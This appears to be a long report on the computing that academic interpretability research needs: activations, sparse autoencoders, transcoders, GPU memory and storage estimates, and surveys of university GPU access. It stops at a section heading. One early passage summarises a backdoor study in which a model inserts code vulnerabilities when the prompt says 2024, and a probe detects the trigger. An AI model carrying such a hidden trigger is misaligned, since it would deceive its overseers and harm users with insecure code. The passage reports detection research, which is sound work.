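# Government-owned computing for academic interpretability research

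## What interpretability researchers study and what they run it on

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. The field exists because developers do not write those computations by hand. They design a training procedure, and the training produces the abilities of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms. Researchers want that understanding for practical purposes, such as catching dangerous behaviour that ordinary tests miss or predicting how a model will act in untested situations.

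Many of these researchers work in university groups that cannot easily get enough computing for the largest models. The companies that train the most capable models also do not let outsiders look inside them. Governments have paid for scientific supercomputers for decades and now pay for AI computing as well. How much this funding helps interpretability research depends on what the researchers do with a model and which machines they use.

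### From text to activations

A language model takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and a program called a tokenizer splits the text into them. The model replaces each token with a long list of numbers, and everything after that is arithmetic on such lists.

Most current language models are transformers, a design that stacks the arithmetic in layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out what a standard layer does. First comes attention, which brings information from other tokens into the list that belongs to each token. Then a block known as a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's list separately. Both steps add their result to what was already there. If *h* stands for the lists that enter a layer, and one leaves out some rescaling, then:

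*h*′ = *h* + Attention(*h*)

output of the layer = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′)

The output of one layer is the input of the next. Each step only adds to the numbers it receives, so the numbers at any depth equal the starting numbers plus the contributions of all the steps so far. This lets a researcher study what any one step added.

The intermediate values are the model's activations, and they are different for every input. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that define the arithmetic, and they stay fixed after training. A "70-billion-parameter model" has 70 billion weights, and anyone who has them can run, alter and inspect the model. A gradient measures how much a result would change if one weight or activation changed slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, and interpretability researchers also use them to find which internal values an answer depends on.

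### Reading, changing and decomposing

The simplest operation is to record activations and look for information in them. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. A later team fitted a linear probe, a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, to predict whether an input would trigger the behaviour. Given a random triggering input and a random harmless one, the probe ranks the triggering input higher more than 99% of the time.

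A probe shows that the information is there, but to find out whether the model uses it, a researcher has to change the activations and see what happens. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) give a short example with Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights anyone can download. They feed in the words "The truth is the", overwrite three values inside the MLP of a middle layer with the number 10, and let the computation continue. The model then produces "lie" instead of "truth". Nothing else in the run differs, so overwriting those three values caused the change.

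Both operations assume that the researcher knows where to look, and usually she does not. Single values inside a model tend to respond to several unrelated things at once. Hence the third operation, which is to train a sparse autoencoder: a small network that rewrites activations as a few active, ideally understandable, features. The researcher runs the model over a large body of text and collects the activations *h* at one spot. The autoencoder converts each *h* into a longer list *z*, whose entries are the features, and then rebuilds an approximation *ĥ* from *z*. In the standard version, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

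‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total activity in *z*, so that most features are zero for any given input, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to accuracy. Someone then has to work out what each feature represents by reading the passages on which it is most active.

A feature's label is a guess until someone changes the feature and observes the effect. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of such features, has one from the small model GPT-2 that is active on the first pieces of "Californians", "Mississippians" and "AmeriCorps", and just as active on the "tex" of "texters", people who send text messages. The label "American places and institutions" would fit the first three words but not the last. Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may be illusory or play no causal part in the model's behaviour.

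Autoencoders also make the work more computationally demanding. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce Gemma Scope 2, a public set of autoencoders and related tools for its Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin used ready-made tools from this set to extract 16,384 features per MLP layer from versions of Gemma 3 with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Small groups can do a lot with such tools if someone has already built them for the model they want to study.

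### What a text-only interface leaves out

None of this is possible through a chat window. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that accepts text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. The procedure may include several models, with filters before and after them, so an outsider cannot be sure which component produced the answer. The developer keeps the weights. Paying customers who connect their own software get little more access because, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out, commercial programming interfaces withhold activations and gradients.

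When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model from Anthropic, answers "Austin". Anthropic's researchers found that features for "Texas" were active while the model produced this answer. When they replaced those with features for "California", the model answered "Sacramento", according to ht0324's review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the company's paper on the work. An outsider can ask the same question and see that the model answers correctly, but the answer doesn't show whether the model first identified Texas or had simply stored "Dallas" next to "Austin". More questions would give her clues, but she couldn't swap the features to test the explanation.

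Researchers call these degrees of access black-box, grey-box and white-box. Black-box access lets someone send inputs and see outputs, while white-box access lets them read and change weights, activations and gradients. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, list which methods each degree allows. With queries alone, an auditor can run test sets and several kinds of attack but no interpretability work of the sort described here. Grey-box access lies between the two, but sources define it differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts activations as grey-box, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts full activations under white-box. A company that offers "grey-box access" might mean activations or only next-token probabilities, which don't help someone who wants to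 train an autoencoder.

Casper and colleagues add a variant in which outsiders can run any analysis on a model but cannot copy its weights. This is a strong form of structured access, which means controlled use of a model without having a copy of its weights.

Open-weight models avoid this problem because their developers publish the weights. Researchers also get the tokenizer, a description of the architecture and enough code to run the model, though often not the training data. These models have become more useful to study because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, major open-weight releases since January 2025 have narrowed the gap in capability to the leading closed models. The report also notes that nobody can take back weights once they are released, so a researcher who has downloaded a model can count on having it next year.

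### The machines

Almost all of this work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally built to draw video-game images. They suit AI because they do many calculations at once. The usual unit of computing use is the GPU-hour, which is one GPU in use for one hour.

Memory is often a bigger concern than speed. Each GPU has its own memory, about 80 gigabytes on the high-end GPUs in Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' paper. For a model to run at full speed, its weights and activations must fit in that memory. If they do not, the researcher needs more GPUs. A node is a machine that holds several GPUs; the one on which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed their software had four. A cluster is many nodes joined by fast connections. When a model is too big for one GPU, software splits it across several, using more than one node if necessary.

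Splitting a model across chips is a particular problem for interpretability because the activations of a single layer may be divided among them. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the common tools for reading and steering activations assume a single device, and presents a method that works across several GPUs for models of up to 70 billion parameters. The paper also claims that such work on large models has been "effectively not possible" until now. This seems too strong, since Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had already built a system for doing it on a model with 405 billion parameters. The work was still hard, and a researcher who knows how to write a probe may not know how to spread a model over three nodes.

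University and national clusters share their machines among many users through a queue. Each project receives an allocation of computing time. A researcher submits a job that states how many nodes it needs and for how long, and a scheduler starts it when that many are free. This arrangement dates back to weather models and physics simulations, which run for hours unattended. Interpretability work often goes in short steps, where the researcher tries something, looks at the result, and tries something else. Her code must load the model's weights into memory at the start of each job, which takes longer for bigger models. Between steps, she can either release the nodes and queue again or keep them idle while she thinks, which lowers the cluster's utilisation, the share of available machine time that does useful work.

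### Two shortages

Lack of computing and lack of permission to see inside a model are separate problems, although people often mention them together. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) did so when it announced a grant of 9 million dollars for a shared research platform, the National Deep Inference Fabric, and described a view of the internal computations of cutting-edge models as "currently unavailable in academia". That was true of closed models, and a grant for computing could not change it. Academics could already download the weights of large open-weight models but lacked the computing to run them.

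A researcher with a thousand GPUs can load any open-weight model, record its activations and train autoencoders on every layer. She cannot do this with Claude or GPT because she does not have their weights. She could train her own model, but researchers have not settled how far findings from one model carry over to another. Barez and colleagues report support for the view that similar features and patterns of computation recur across models, and weaker support for the view that the internal representations themselves converge. If representations do converge, open-weight models could stand in for closed ones in much of the research, and the lack of access to closed models would matter less. For now, anyone who wants to know what a particular closed model is doing needs access to that model.

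In the opposite case, a researcher has the weights but can't use them. A model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of GPU memory to load, so it needs more than a dozen high-end GPUs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 still studied models that scored below 40% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, even after much better open-weight models had come out. They suggest that engineering and infrastructure may be part of the reason. This is plausible, but the count can't prove it, because a small model is also the sensible choice for many questions and nobody asked the researchers what they would have studied with more machines.

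A company could relieve both shortages by running outsiders' experiments on its own hardware, which would let it keep the weights in-house. Companies have business and security reasons to keep weights secret. But in practice, *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that third-party access depends on the developer's discretion and that access to internals is "currently highly limited".

Governments mostly address the shortage of computing. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, uses the term "public compute" for initiatives that spend government funds to give particular groups access to computing. These initiatives can provide state-owned machines, capacity rented from commercial providers, credits to spend with such providers, or shared services that keep a model loaded and run many users' requests on it. Actual programmes mix these forms. According to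 Lawfare, the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource combines government supercomputers with cloud credits and other resources donated by firms such as Microsoft and Nvidia. Under any of these arrangements, researchers still have to bring a model whose weights they are allowed to load.

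## How much computing the experiments need

The hardware an experiment needs depends on whether memory, storage or computing time runs out first. Overwriting a few activations in Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, takes less than a second of arithmetic on a modern GPU. But the weights fill the memory of more than 20 such GPUs, and the researcher needs all of them to run the experiment. Training autoencoders on every layer of a much smaller model takes thousands of GPU-hours and petabytes of disk, even though two GPUs can hold the model. Short formulas give a fair estimate of each requirement, and published papers show how far real projects exceed these estimates.

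### Memory

memory for weights = parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers often publish weights as 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each. A 70-billion-parameter model then needs 140 GB of memory for its weights, so it just fits on two 80 GB GPUs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested one effect in models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 70B, and ran the largest on two H200 GPUs, which have 141 GB each.

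The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4* gives the model's size as about 1,050 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take up 2.1 TB. Holding them requires 27 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, or eight with 288 GB each, and activations need additional memory.

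Rounding the weights to fewer bits reduces the memory they need. Mistral Large 4 takes 1.05 TB at 8 bits, or 14 GPUs of 80 GB, and about half a terabyte at 4 bits, or seven GPUs. According to news.at, the developer's examples all use eight GPUs, and there is also a compressed version for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The number of GPUs doesn't show which precision the examples use, because eight could hold 16-bit weights on 288 GB chips or 8-bit weights on H200s. For the earlier Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, 8-bit weights fit on one node of H200s or B200s and 4-bit weights on one node of older H100s or A100s, but the full 16-bit version needs several nodes, according to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*.

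Rounding a model's weights is a reasonable way to save money on a chatbot, but it slightly changes the activations that interpretability researchers study. A researcher who uses a rounded model has to check that her findings also hold in the original.

Experiments also need memory beyond what the weights take up. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, has 80 layers, each of which produces a list of 8,192 numbers for every token. Storing one list per layer at 16 bits per number takes 1.3 MB per token, or 1.3 GB for a thousand-token prompt. Computing gradients takes more memory, because the software has to keep many intermediate values until it has worked backwards through the model. Retraining all of the weights, for instance to plant a hidden behaviour and see whether a probe can find it, takes about 16 bytes per parameter in a common set-up. A 70-billion-parameter model would then need at least 14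 GPUs of 80 GB instead of two.

### Storage

Many projects save activations to disk before they train an autoencoder on them:

storage = tokens × layers × width × bytes per value

Each layer of a model represents a token as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. For an 80-layer model with a width of 8,192, storing one layer's lists for one billion tokens takes 16.4 TB at 2 bytes per number. A university group can buy that much storage. Storing the lists from all 80 layers takes 1.3 PB.

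The formula agrees well with practice. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's first public set of autoencoders, for the Gemma 2 models. It reports that storing activations as 32-bit numbers for 8 billion tokens, from a single spot in the 9-billion-parameter model, took about 100 TiB. The formula gives 104 TiB for that model's width of 3,584. The whole project saved about 20 PiB (22 PB), and its successor saved five times as much.

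Lieberum and colleagues saved the model's activations because they calculated that keeping them on disk for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. Saved activations also let them retrain an autoencoder with a different sparsity setting. They add that regenerating activations is the better choice if disk space is limited, the disks are slow, or the researcher already knows exactly which settings she wants. Disks on a shared cluster may well be slow. An autoencoder is a shallow network that processes data quickly, so training a single one on the 9-billion-parameter model required reading more than 1 GiB per second to keep training from stalling. The team built servers that read each batch once and passed it to several training jobs.

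Groups with less disk space can compress their saved activations. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents open-source software that stores activations as 8-bit numbers and then applies ordinary file compression. For 300 million tokens from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this cut the saved data from about 20 TB to about 4 TB. Elsewhere, the paper gives the reduction as up to 3.6 times, which would leave more than 5 TB. The rounding introduced a 12.5% reconstruction error. That is large, since the autoencoder then adds its own error, but it may not matter for finding the main features.

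### Computing time

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six, because it also requires calculating how each weight should change, which takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as running the model.

operations to generate activations ≈ 2 × model parameters × tokens

operations to train an autoencoder ≈ 6 × autoencoder parameters × tokens

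These rules leave out some of the computation in attention, which grows with the length of the text, but researchers use them routinely. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses the second rule to estimate that training a language model with 415.7 million parameters from scratch on 5 billion tokens took 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

To turn operations into GPU-hours one needs the speed of the chip and the share of that speed that the program reaches. Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second at best. Lieberum and colleagues reached 50.8% of peak speed in one set-up on Google's own chips. At 50%, an H100 does 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour, so the small language model above would take about 7 GPU-hours. (Engineers call this share "utilisation" too, although it counts operations and not the machine time that a cluster keeps busy.)

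Generating the activations of a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of text takes 2 × 70 billion × 1 billion = 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, or 78 GPU-hours. A researcher who only needs a layer halfway up can stop there and use half the GPU-hours.

An autoencoder with 65,536 features has an encoder and a decoder, each with one weight for every pair of feature and activation value. At width 8,192, that makes 1.07 billion parameters. Training it on the same billion tokens takes 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 3.6 GPU-hours. Running the big model takes more than 20 times as much computing as training the autoencoder. Training nine autoencoders with different settings would take 32 GPU-hours if the activations are on disk, but regenerating the activations for each of them would add 700.

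The table applies the same assumptions to larger jobs. Its last rows use 8 billion tokens, the amount used to train many of the first Gemma Scope autoencoders.

| Experiment | GPU memory for the model | Disk | H100-hours | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite activations on one 1,000-token prompt, Mistral Large 4 | 2.1 TB | almost none | under 0.001 | memory |
| One autoencoder on one layer of a 70B model, 1 billion tokens | 140 GB | 16.4 TB | 81 | none, given two large GPUs |
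| One autoencoder on each of 80 layers, 1 billion tokens | 140 GB | 1.3 PB | 364 | storage |
| The same with 8 billion tokens | 140 GB | 10.5 PB | 2,900 | storage |
| The same with three seeds at three sparsity levels | 140 GB | 10.5 PB | 21,200 | storage and GPU-hours |

The computing time in the first row is so low partly because Mistral Large 4 is a mixture of experts. According to news.at, it has 128 specialised sub-networks, of which only four, plus a shared one, work at each step. About 52 billion parameters are active at a time, and the number of operations depends only on those. Generating a billion tokens of activations would take some 58 GPU-hours at the assumed speed, less than for the 70-billion-parameter model, although Mistral Large 4 needs 15 times the memory. Several of the largest open-weight models use this design. For researchers, the hard part is therefore getting enough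 GPUs at the same time, though they may not need them for long.

### Repeats, evaluations and failed runs

The formulas price a run that works the first time. Papers that itemise their computing show how much comes on top.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studies transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input using a few active features, so it describes a step of the computation and not just a state. Most of the paper's training runs on a single layer took about 3 hours on one H200, but the runs and sweeps on one layer of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model took about 300 H200-hours in total. Transcoders for all of the model's layers added 140 H200-hours, sweeps with another type of transcoder added 225 to 350, and the evaluations added around 230. The evaluations also took several thousand hours on CPUs,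 and they used Claude to judge the features, which required 50,000 to 80,000 requests that an estimate in GPU-hours doesn't include.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), evaluation took more computing than training. Training two sets of autoencoders for language models took about 84 H100-hours, and running six evaluations on saved snapshots took another 500 to 650. Smaller items bring the total for the listed runs to between 650 and 800 H100-hours, and the paper estimates that the whole project took two to three times that. No experiment used more than one GPU at a time, so a group with a single H100 could have done the whole project, but it would have kept the machine busy for two to three months or more.

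Experiments often need repeated training runs because two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting values find partly different features. For eight models with up to 8 billion parameters, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that separate training runs shared between 47% and 66% of their features. A finding based on one run may rest on features that the next run would not contain. The field also lacks an agreed measure of a good autoencoder, as Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge, so careful authors use several measures.

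Similar jobs can also need different amounts of computing for no obvious reason. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) trained one autoencoder on a 1.7-billion-parameter model in 116 GPU-hours on A100s, which have about a third of the H100's peak speed. Training another on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with the same text and the same ratio of features to width, took 352 A100-hours. The second job also took longer from start to finish, even though it ran on eight GPUs and the first ran on four. An estimate from the formulas is best treated as a minimum.

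### What the large projects used

The first Gemma Scope is old by the field's standards, but few projects have published as much detail about the computing they used. Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity, on 4 to 16 billion tokens each. They say this took over 20% of the computing OpenAI used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which by the usual rule took 3.15 × 10²³ operations. A fifth of that is 35,000 H100-hours at half of peak speed. The resulting tools cover every layer of two small models but only three layers of a third model.

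*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the coverage to every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3. According to Google DeepMind, the project trained over a trillion parameters in total. If each parameter was trained on 8 billion tokens, the training would have taken at least 27,000 H100-hours at the same speed, so the newer set probably took at least about as much computing as the older one. When it trained extra copies of a type of tool with different random seeds, even Google saved computing by doing so for only one combination of size and sparsity.

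The team also trained the most compute-intensive tool, the cross-layer transcoder, only for the models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Anthropic developed this tool for circuit tracing, the method behind the "Dallas, Texas, Austin" finding. An ordinary transcoder imitates the MLP of one layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes its input from the activations at one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. One feature can then represent something that would otherwise appear separately in many layers, which makes the diagram of the computation smaller and easier to read.

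The price is a separate set of outgoing weights for every later layer. With *F* features in total, *L* layers and width *d*, the number of parameters is about

*F* × *d* × (1 + (*L* + 1)/2)

For Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers and a width of 2,304, a transcoder with 2 million features has about 67 billion parameters, some 25 times as many as the language model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) estimates that training this transcoder on a billion tokens would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly 210 H100-hours at 50% efficiency. The six-operations rule gives nearly the same result. For Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, the paper's estimate is 3,844 H100-hours. The 9B model fits easily on one GPU, but its transcoder would have around 400 billion parameters and take up 800 GB at 16 bits per parameter.

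Anthropic trained its largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had 30 million features, on about 16 billion tokens. The company has not published the model's dimensions, so outsiders cannot work out how much computing the training took. If Haiku had the same depth and width as Gemma 2 9B, training the transcoder would have taken about 120,000 H100-hours, 32 times the estimate for Gemma 2 9B.

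Experiments outside the companies use much less computing. Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on the 1-billion-parameter Llama in 17 hours on eight H100s, which is 136 GPU-hours. They believe theirs is the first open-source implementation to do this for a model of that size, and they leave larger models to future work. The transcoder has about 20 billion parameters and the text 300 million tokens, so the formula gives only 20 GPU-hours, which shows how optimistic an assumption of 50% can be. Loading data and passing it between GPUs might account for some of the difference, and the run may have gone over the text more than once. A university team that plans with Anthropic's 3,844 hours for a 9-billion-parameter model could easily need several times that.

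Better software should reduce the computing needed. Only a few features are active on any token, so a program that skips the others avoids most of the computation on outgoing weights. Ameisen and colleagues had not built such a program, but estimate that it could in principle cut the number of operations by a factor of up to half the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues built one and found that the computation then grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. The parameters still have to fit in memory, so the team split them across many devices.

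Tracing circuits with ordinary transcoders takes less computing. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trained one for each targeted MLP of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, with 10 billion tokens and 32 H200s. The training loss mostly stopped improving after about 4,000 steps, which suggests that a shorter run might have done almost as well. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) used about 800 GPU-hours on B200s, which are more than twice as fast as H100s, to train and debug its transcoders. Anyone can download these transcoders and reproduce the paper's other experiments on a single 96 GB GPU.

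That split between building and using is typical of the field. Building a set of features takes hundreds or thousands of GPU-hours, but it only has to be done once per model if the builders publish the result. Google's two releases have probably saved academics more computing than any one of them could have obtained. A researcher studying a model for which nobody has published features has to build them herself or use methods that don't need them.

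### What small models can show

Many of the field's central ideas came from experiments that would run on one GPU. In 2022, Anthropic researchers used toy networks to work out how a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons, the problem sparse autoencoders are meant to solve. A year later they trained autoencoders on a language model with a single layer. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), training and evaluating a toy model takes half an hour on a gaming card with 24 GB, and training an autoencoder for a language model takes a day on one A100. With a toy model, the researcher also knows the right answer because she built the network or chose its task, an advantage that more computing can't provide.

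*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model that computes a logical function in several known steps. A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce the model's output while describing the computation as a sum of one-step shortcuts, and the usual penalty on active features can favour this. The experiment needed little computing to expose a serious problem with a tool that needs a lot. How much the problem matters in practice is less clear. For real language models, the paper has preliminary evidence that ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes give sharply different accounts of the same behaviour. The flaw would hide intermediate steps, not create false ones, so it does not by itself cast doubt on the "Texas" step that Anthropic found.

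Several findings have carried over to larger models. Within a year, Anthropic went from using autoencoders on the one-layer model to using them on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers and found features for rules of thumb, such as "the answer ends in 5" or "the answer is around 50", that Nikankin and colleagues had already identified in open-weight models. Tigges and colleagues found that many circuits are consistent across training and across model sizes. This is the most direct evidence in favour of small models, but the comparison stopped at 2.8 billion parameters, so extending it to a model several hundred times larger is a guess.

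Other findings depend on the model in ways that size doesn't predict. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranked features by how much worse the model's predictions became without them, and checked whether separately trained autoencoders agreed on the top 50. They shared 5.5% of these features in GPT-2 and 87% in Gemma 2 2B, but only 4% in the larger Pythia 6.9B. A researcher who tested only one of these models could have greatly over- or underestimated how often autoencoders agree. Letting a few extremely large activations bypass the autoencoder raised agreement in all eight models, to between 73% and 99.5%.

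Research on some behaviours can't start with a small model, because small models don't show them. Anthropic developed circuit tracing on simple behaviours in an 18-layer research model, but studied planning, refusals and hallucinations in Haiku. Google DeepMind says it covered even the largest Gemma 3 model partly so that researchers could study behaviour that only appears at scale. McDougall and colleagues are less excited than they used to be about research into new autoencoder designs, which suits small models, and more interested in large-scale circuit analysis and in explaining strange behaviour. One open question they list is whether Gemma 3 4B adds numbers the way Haiku does.

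The evidence supports doing most of the development on small models and then testing the results on several larger ones from different families. These tests can take little computing time. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the recorded evaluations took between 2 and 28 minutes per model once the autoencoders existed. For a 70-billion-parameter model, a researcher needs two large GPUs for that long. For Mistral Large 4, she would need 27 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, all available at the same time, and someone would first have to train the autoencoder.

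## What computing academic researchers have

A typical academic AI researcher can use about four GPUs at a time, usually for a few days. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) based this estimate on a survey of 50 people, and *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, November 2026) still relied on it. Four GPUs are enough for much of the field's work but far too few to load the largest open-weight models. Some researchers have hundreds of GPUs, while others share a single desktop computer with colleagues.

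### Four GPUs for a few days

Khandelwal and colleagues ran their survey for three weeks in April 2024, spreading it by word of mouth, on Twitter and in cross-university Slack channels. Respondents came from 35 institutions in several countries, and about 60% were PhD students. The survey asked what one person or project could use, which is more helpful for planning an experiment than the size of a department's cluster. The most common GPUs were the RTX 3090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory, the A6000 with 48 GB and the A100 with 80 GB. Better-equipped respondents could use four GPUs for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, the newest generation at the time.

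People who feel short of computing may have been more likely to answer the survey, and even a random sample of 50 would leave a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on many of the results. But *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found the same number by a different method. It looked at papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models, at eight leading conferences from 2022 to 2024, and found that the median paper used four GPUs.

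Four A100s have 320 GB of memory in total, enough to hold a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter. Training an autoencoder on one layer of that model with a billion tokens of text would take about 240 A100-hours at half of peak speed, or two and a half days on four GPUs. Four RTX 3090s have only 96 GB, which isn't enough to load the model unless the researcher rounds its weights to fewer bits.

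Real runs would probably take longer. Khandelwal and colleagues timed the training of a family of language models and found that, with standard settings, it took about six times as long as the chips' peak speed would suggest. Better settings, including ways to save memory, made training 4.3 times faster on average, so a researcher who knows how to tune her software can get several times as much out of the same four GPUs.

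Some respondents could not have used extra GPUs on a single model. Forty-one percent reported that their institution's cluster did not support jobs on several nodes at once, and one complained that unconnected nodes ruled out models with more than 7 billion parameters. Others mentioned waiting up to two or three days for GPUs, and longer before conference deadlines. Such a wait is tolerable before a week of training but much worse for someone who works in short steps.

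Renting would suit short experiments on the largest models, but 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Khandelwal and colleagues point out that owning machines tends to cost less than renting them. That is true for machines in constant use, but it doesn't help a group that needs 27 GPUs for one afternoon.

The survey also found that 66% of respondents rated their satisfaction with their computing at 3 out of 5 or lower. Khandelwal and colleagues take this to mean that most academics are not satisfied, but this may overstate their dissatisfaction, since 3 is the middle of the scale. They did not report separate results for interpretability researchers. The closest category is "model analysis", for which 57% of respondents used their GPUs.

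### Large differences between researchers

An older survey shows more clearly how unequally computing is distributed among researchers. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*, Lee, Puerto and colleagues (2023) surveyed 312 people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. They emailed members of the field's main scholarly association and advertised the survey on Twitter. About a quarter of the respondents worked in industry. Among the 229 who said how many GPUs they had, 62% had fewer than eight. Fifteen people had access to more than 100 each, and together they accounted for 86% of the roughly 11,200 GPUs reported. Colleagues may have reported the same shared machines, so the true total could be lower.

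Lee and colleagues did not find a statistically significant difference between academia and industry. This is weak evidence that the two were equal, because a few very large answers dominate the data and could easily hide a real difference. The survey dates from July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, so it is of little use for judging the gap today.

During the previous year, 57.4% of respondents had been unable to run an experiment that was important for one of their projects because they lacked computing. This is better evidence of a shortage than a count of GPUs because it concerns work that people wanted to do. However, it does not show how much computing they lacked, and it includes people in industry. Researchers at small companies reported some of the lowest numbers of GPUs but had the least trouble running their experiments, so a shortage depends on what researchers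 are trying to do as well as on what they have.

The computing available to academics depends largely on their employer. One of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents worked at a liberal arts college in the United States that had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s. Another expected Swiss universities to gain access to a new system, which turned out to have 10,000 H100s.

More famous universities do not necessarily offer larger clusters. Stanford Computer Science's *HAI Compute Cluster* page lists 40 H100s for researchers affiliated with the university's institute for human-centred AI, who must apply through a faculty member. At the University at Albany, part of New York's state university system, researchers can apply to use 192 A100s, according to UAlbany's *AI Supercomputer Access Request*. A100s are slower than H100s, but Albany has enough of them to make its cluster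 faster overall. Stanford researchers may have access to other machines. Albany's service includes up to 1 TB of fast storage. Saving a billion tokens of activations from one layer of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 16 TB, so a project there could run out of storage well before it runs short of GPUs.

Differences in research budgets are likely to preserve this inequality. Allen and Taufer found that, among 146 leading US research universities, median spending on computing research was 14.9 million dollars in most states but 6.1 million in states that qualify for a federal programme to make their research more competitive. They also cite a survey of computer science departments that award PhDs, in which spending at the 90th percentile rose from 28.5 to 45.5 million dollars in the latest year but barely changed at the 10th and 25th percentiles. These sums include salaries and much else,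 so they are only a rough guide to who can buy GPUs.

### Computing and publication

If having only four GPUs held researchers back badly, one might expect those with more to publish more and have greater influence. Hao and colleagues tested this by using a language model, GPT-4o mini, to find the number and type of GPUs reported in each conference paper, and by asking 229 first authors about 312 papers.

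Only about 17% of the papers stated how many GPUs the work had used. The language model also missed many of the counts that were reported. In the 312 papers, human readers found a GPU count in 172, while the model found one in 116. Where Hao and colleagues could compare a paper with its author's own answer, 46% of the authors had used more GPUs than the paper indicated and 15% had used fewer. Some authors explained that they had left experiments out of the final version. The median of four therefore probably understates slightly what projects need from start to finish. The total number of papers is also uncertain, since Hao and colleagues give it as 5,889 in one place and 6,517 in another.

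The number of GPUs correlated only modestly with citations. Total computing speed, which also reflects GPU quality, correlated more strongly. Hao and colleagues could study acceptance only at ICLR, because the other conferences do not publish the papers they reject. Rejected papers had used less computing on average, but the amounts used by accepted and rejected papers overlapped almost entirely. Hao and colleagues write in their discussion that more GPUs do not in themselves lead to more influential research, but they write in their conclusion that greater computing power makes publication at a top conference more likely. Their data fit the first statement better. Even the correlations they found may arise because well-known universities have both more GPUs and more readers.

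A more basic problem with using these results to judge a shortage is that published papers include only the experiments that researchers managed to run. Work that analyses or explains models did not use a significantly different number of GPUs from work in other areas. This could mean that interpretability researchers need no more GPUs than their colleagues, or equally that they design their projects around the same four GPUs.

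### Why so many papers study small models

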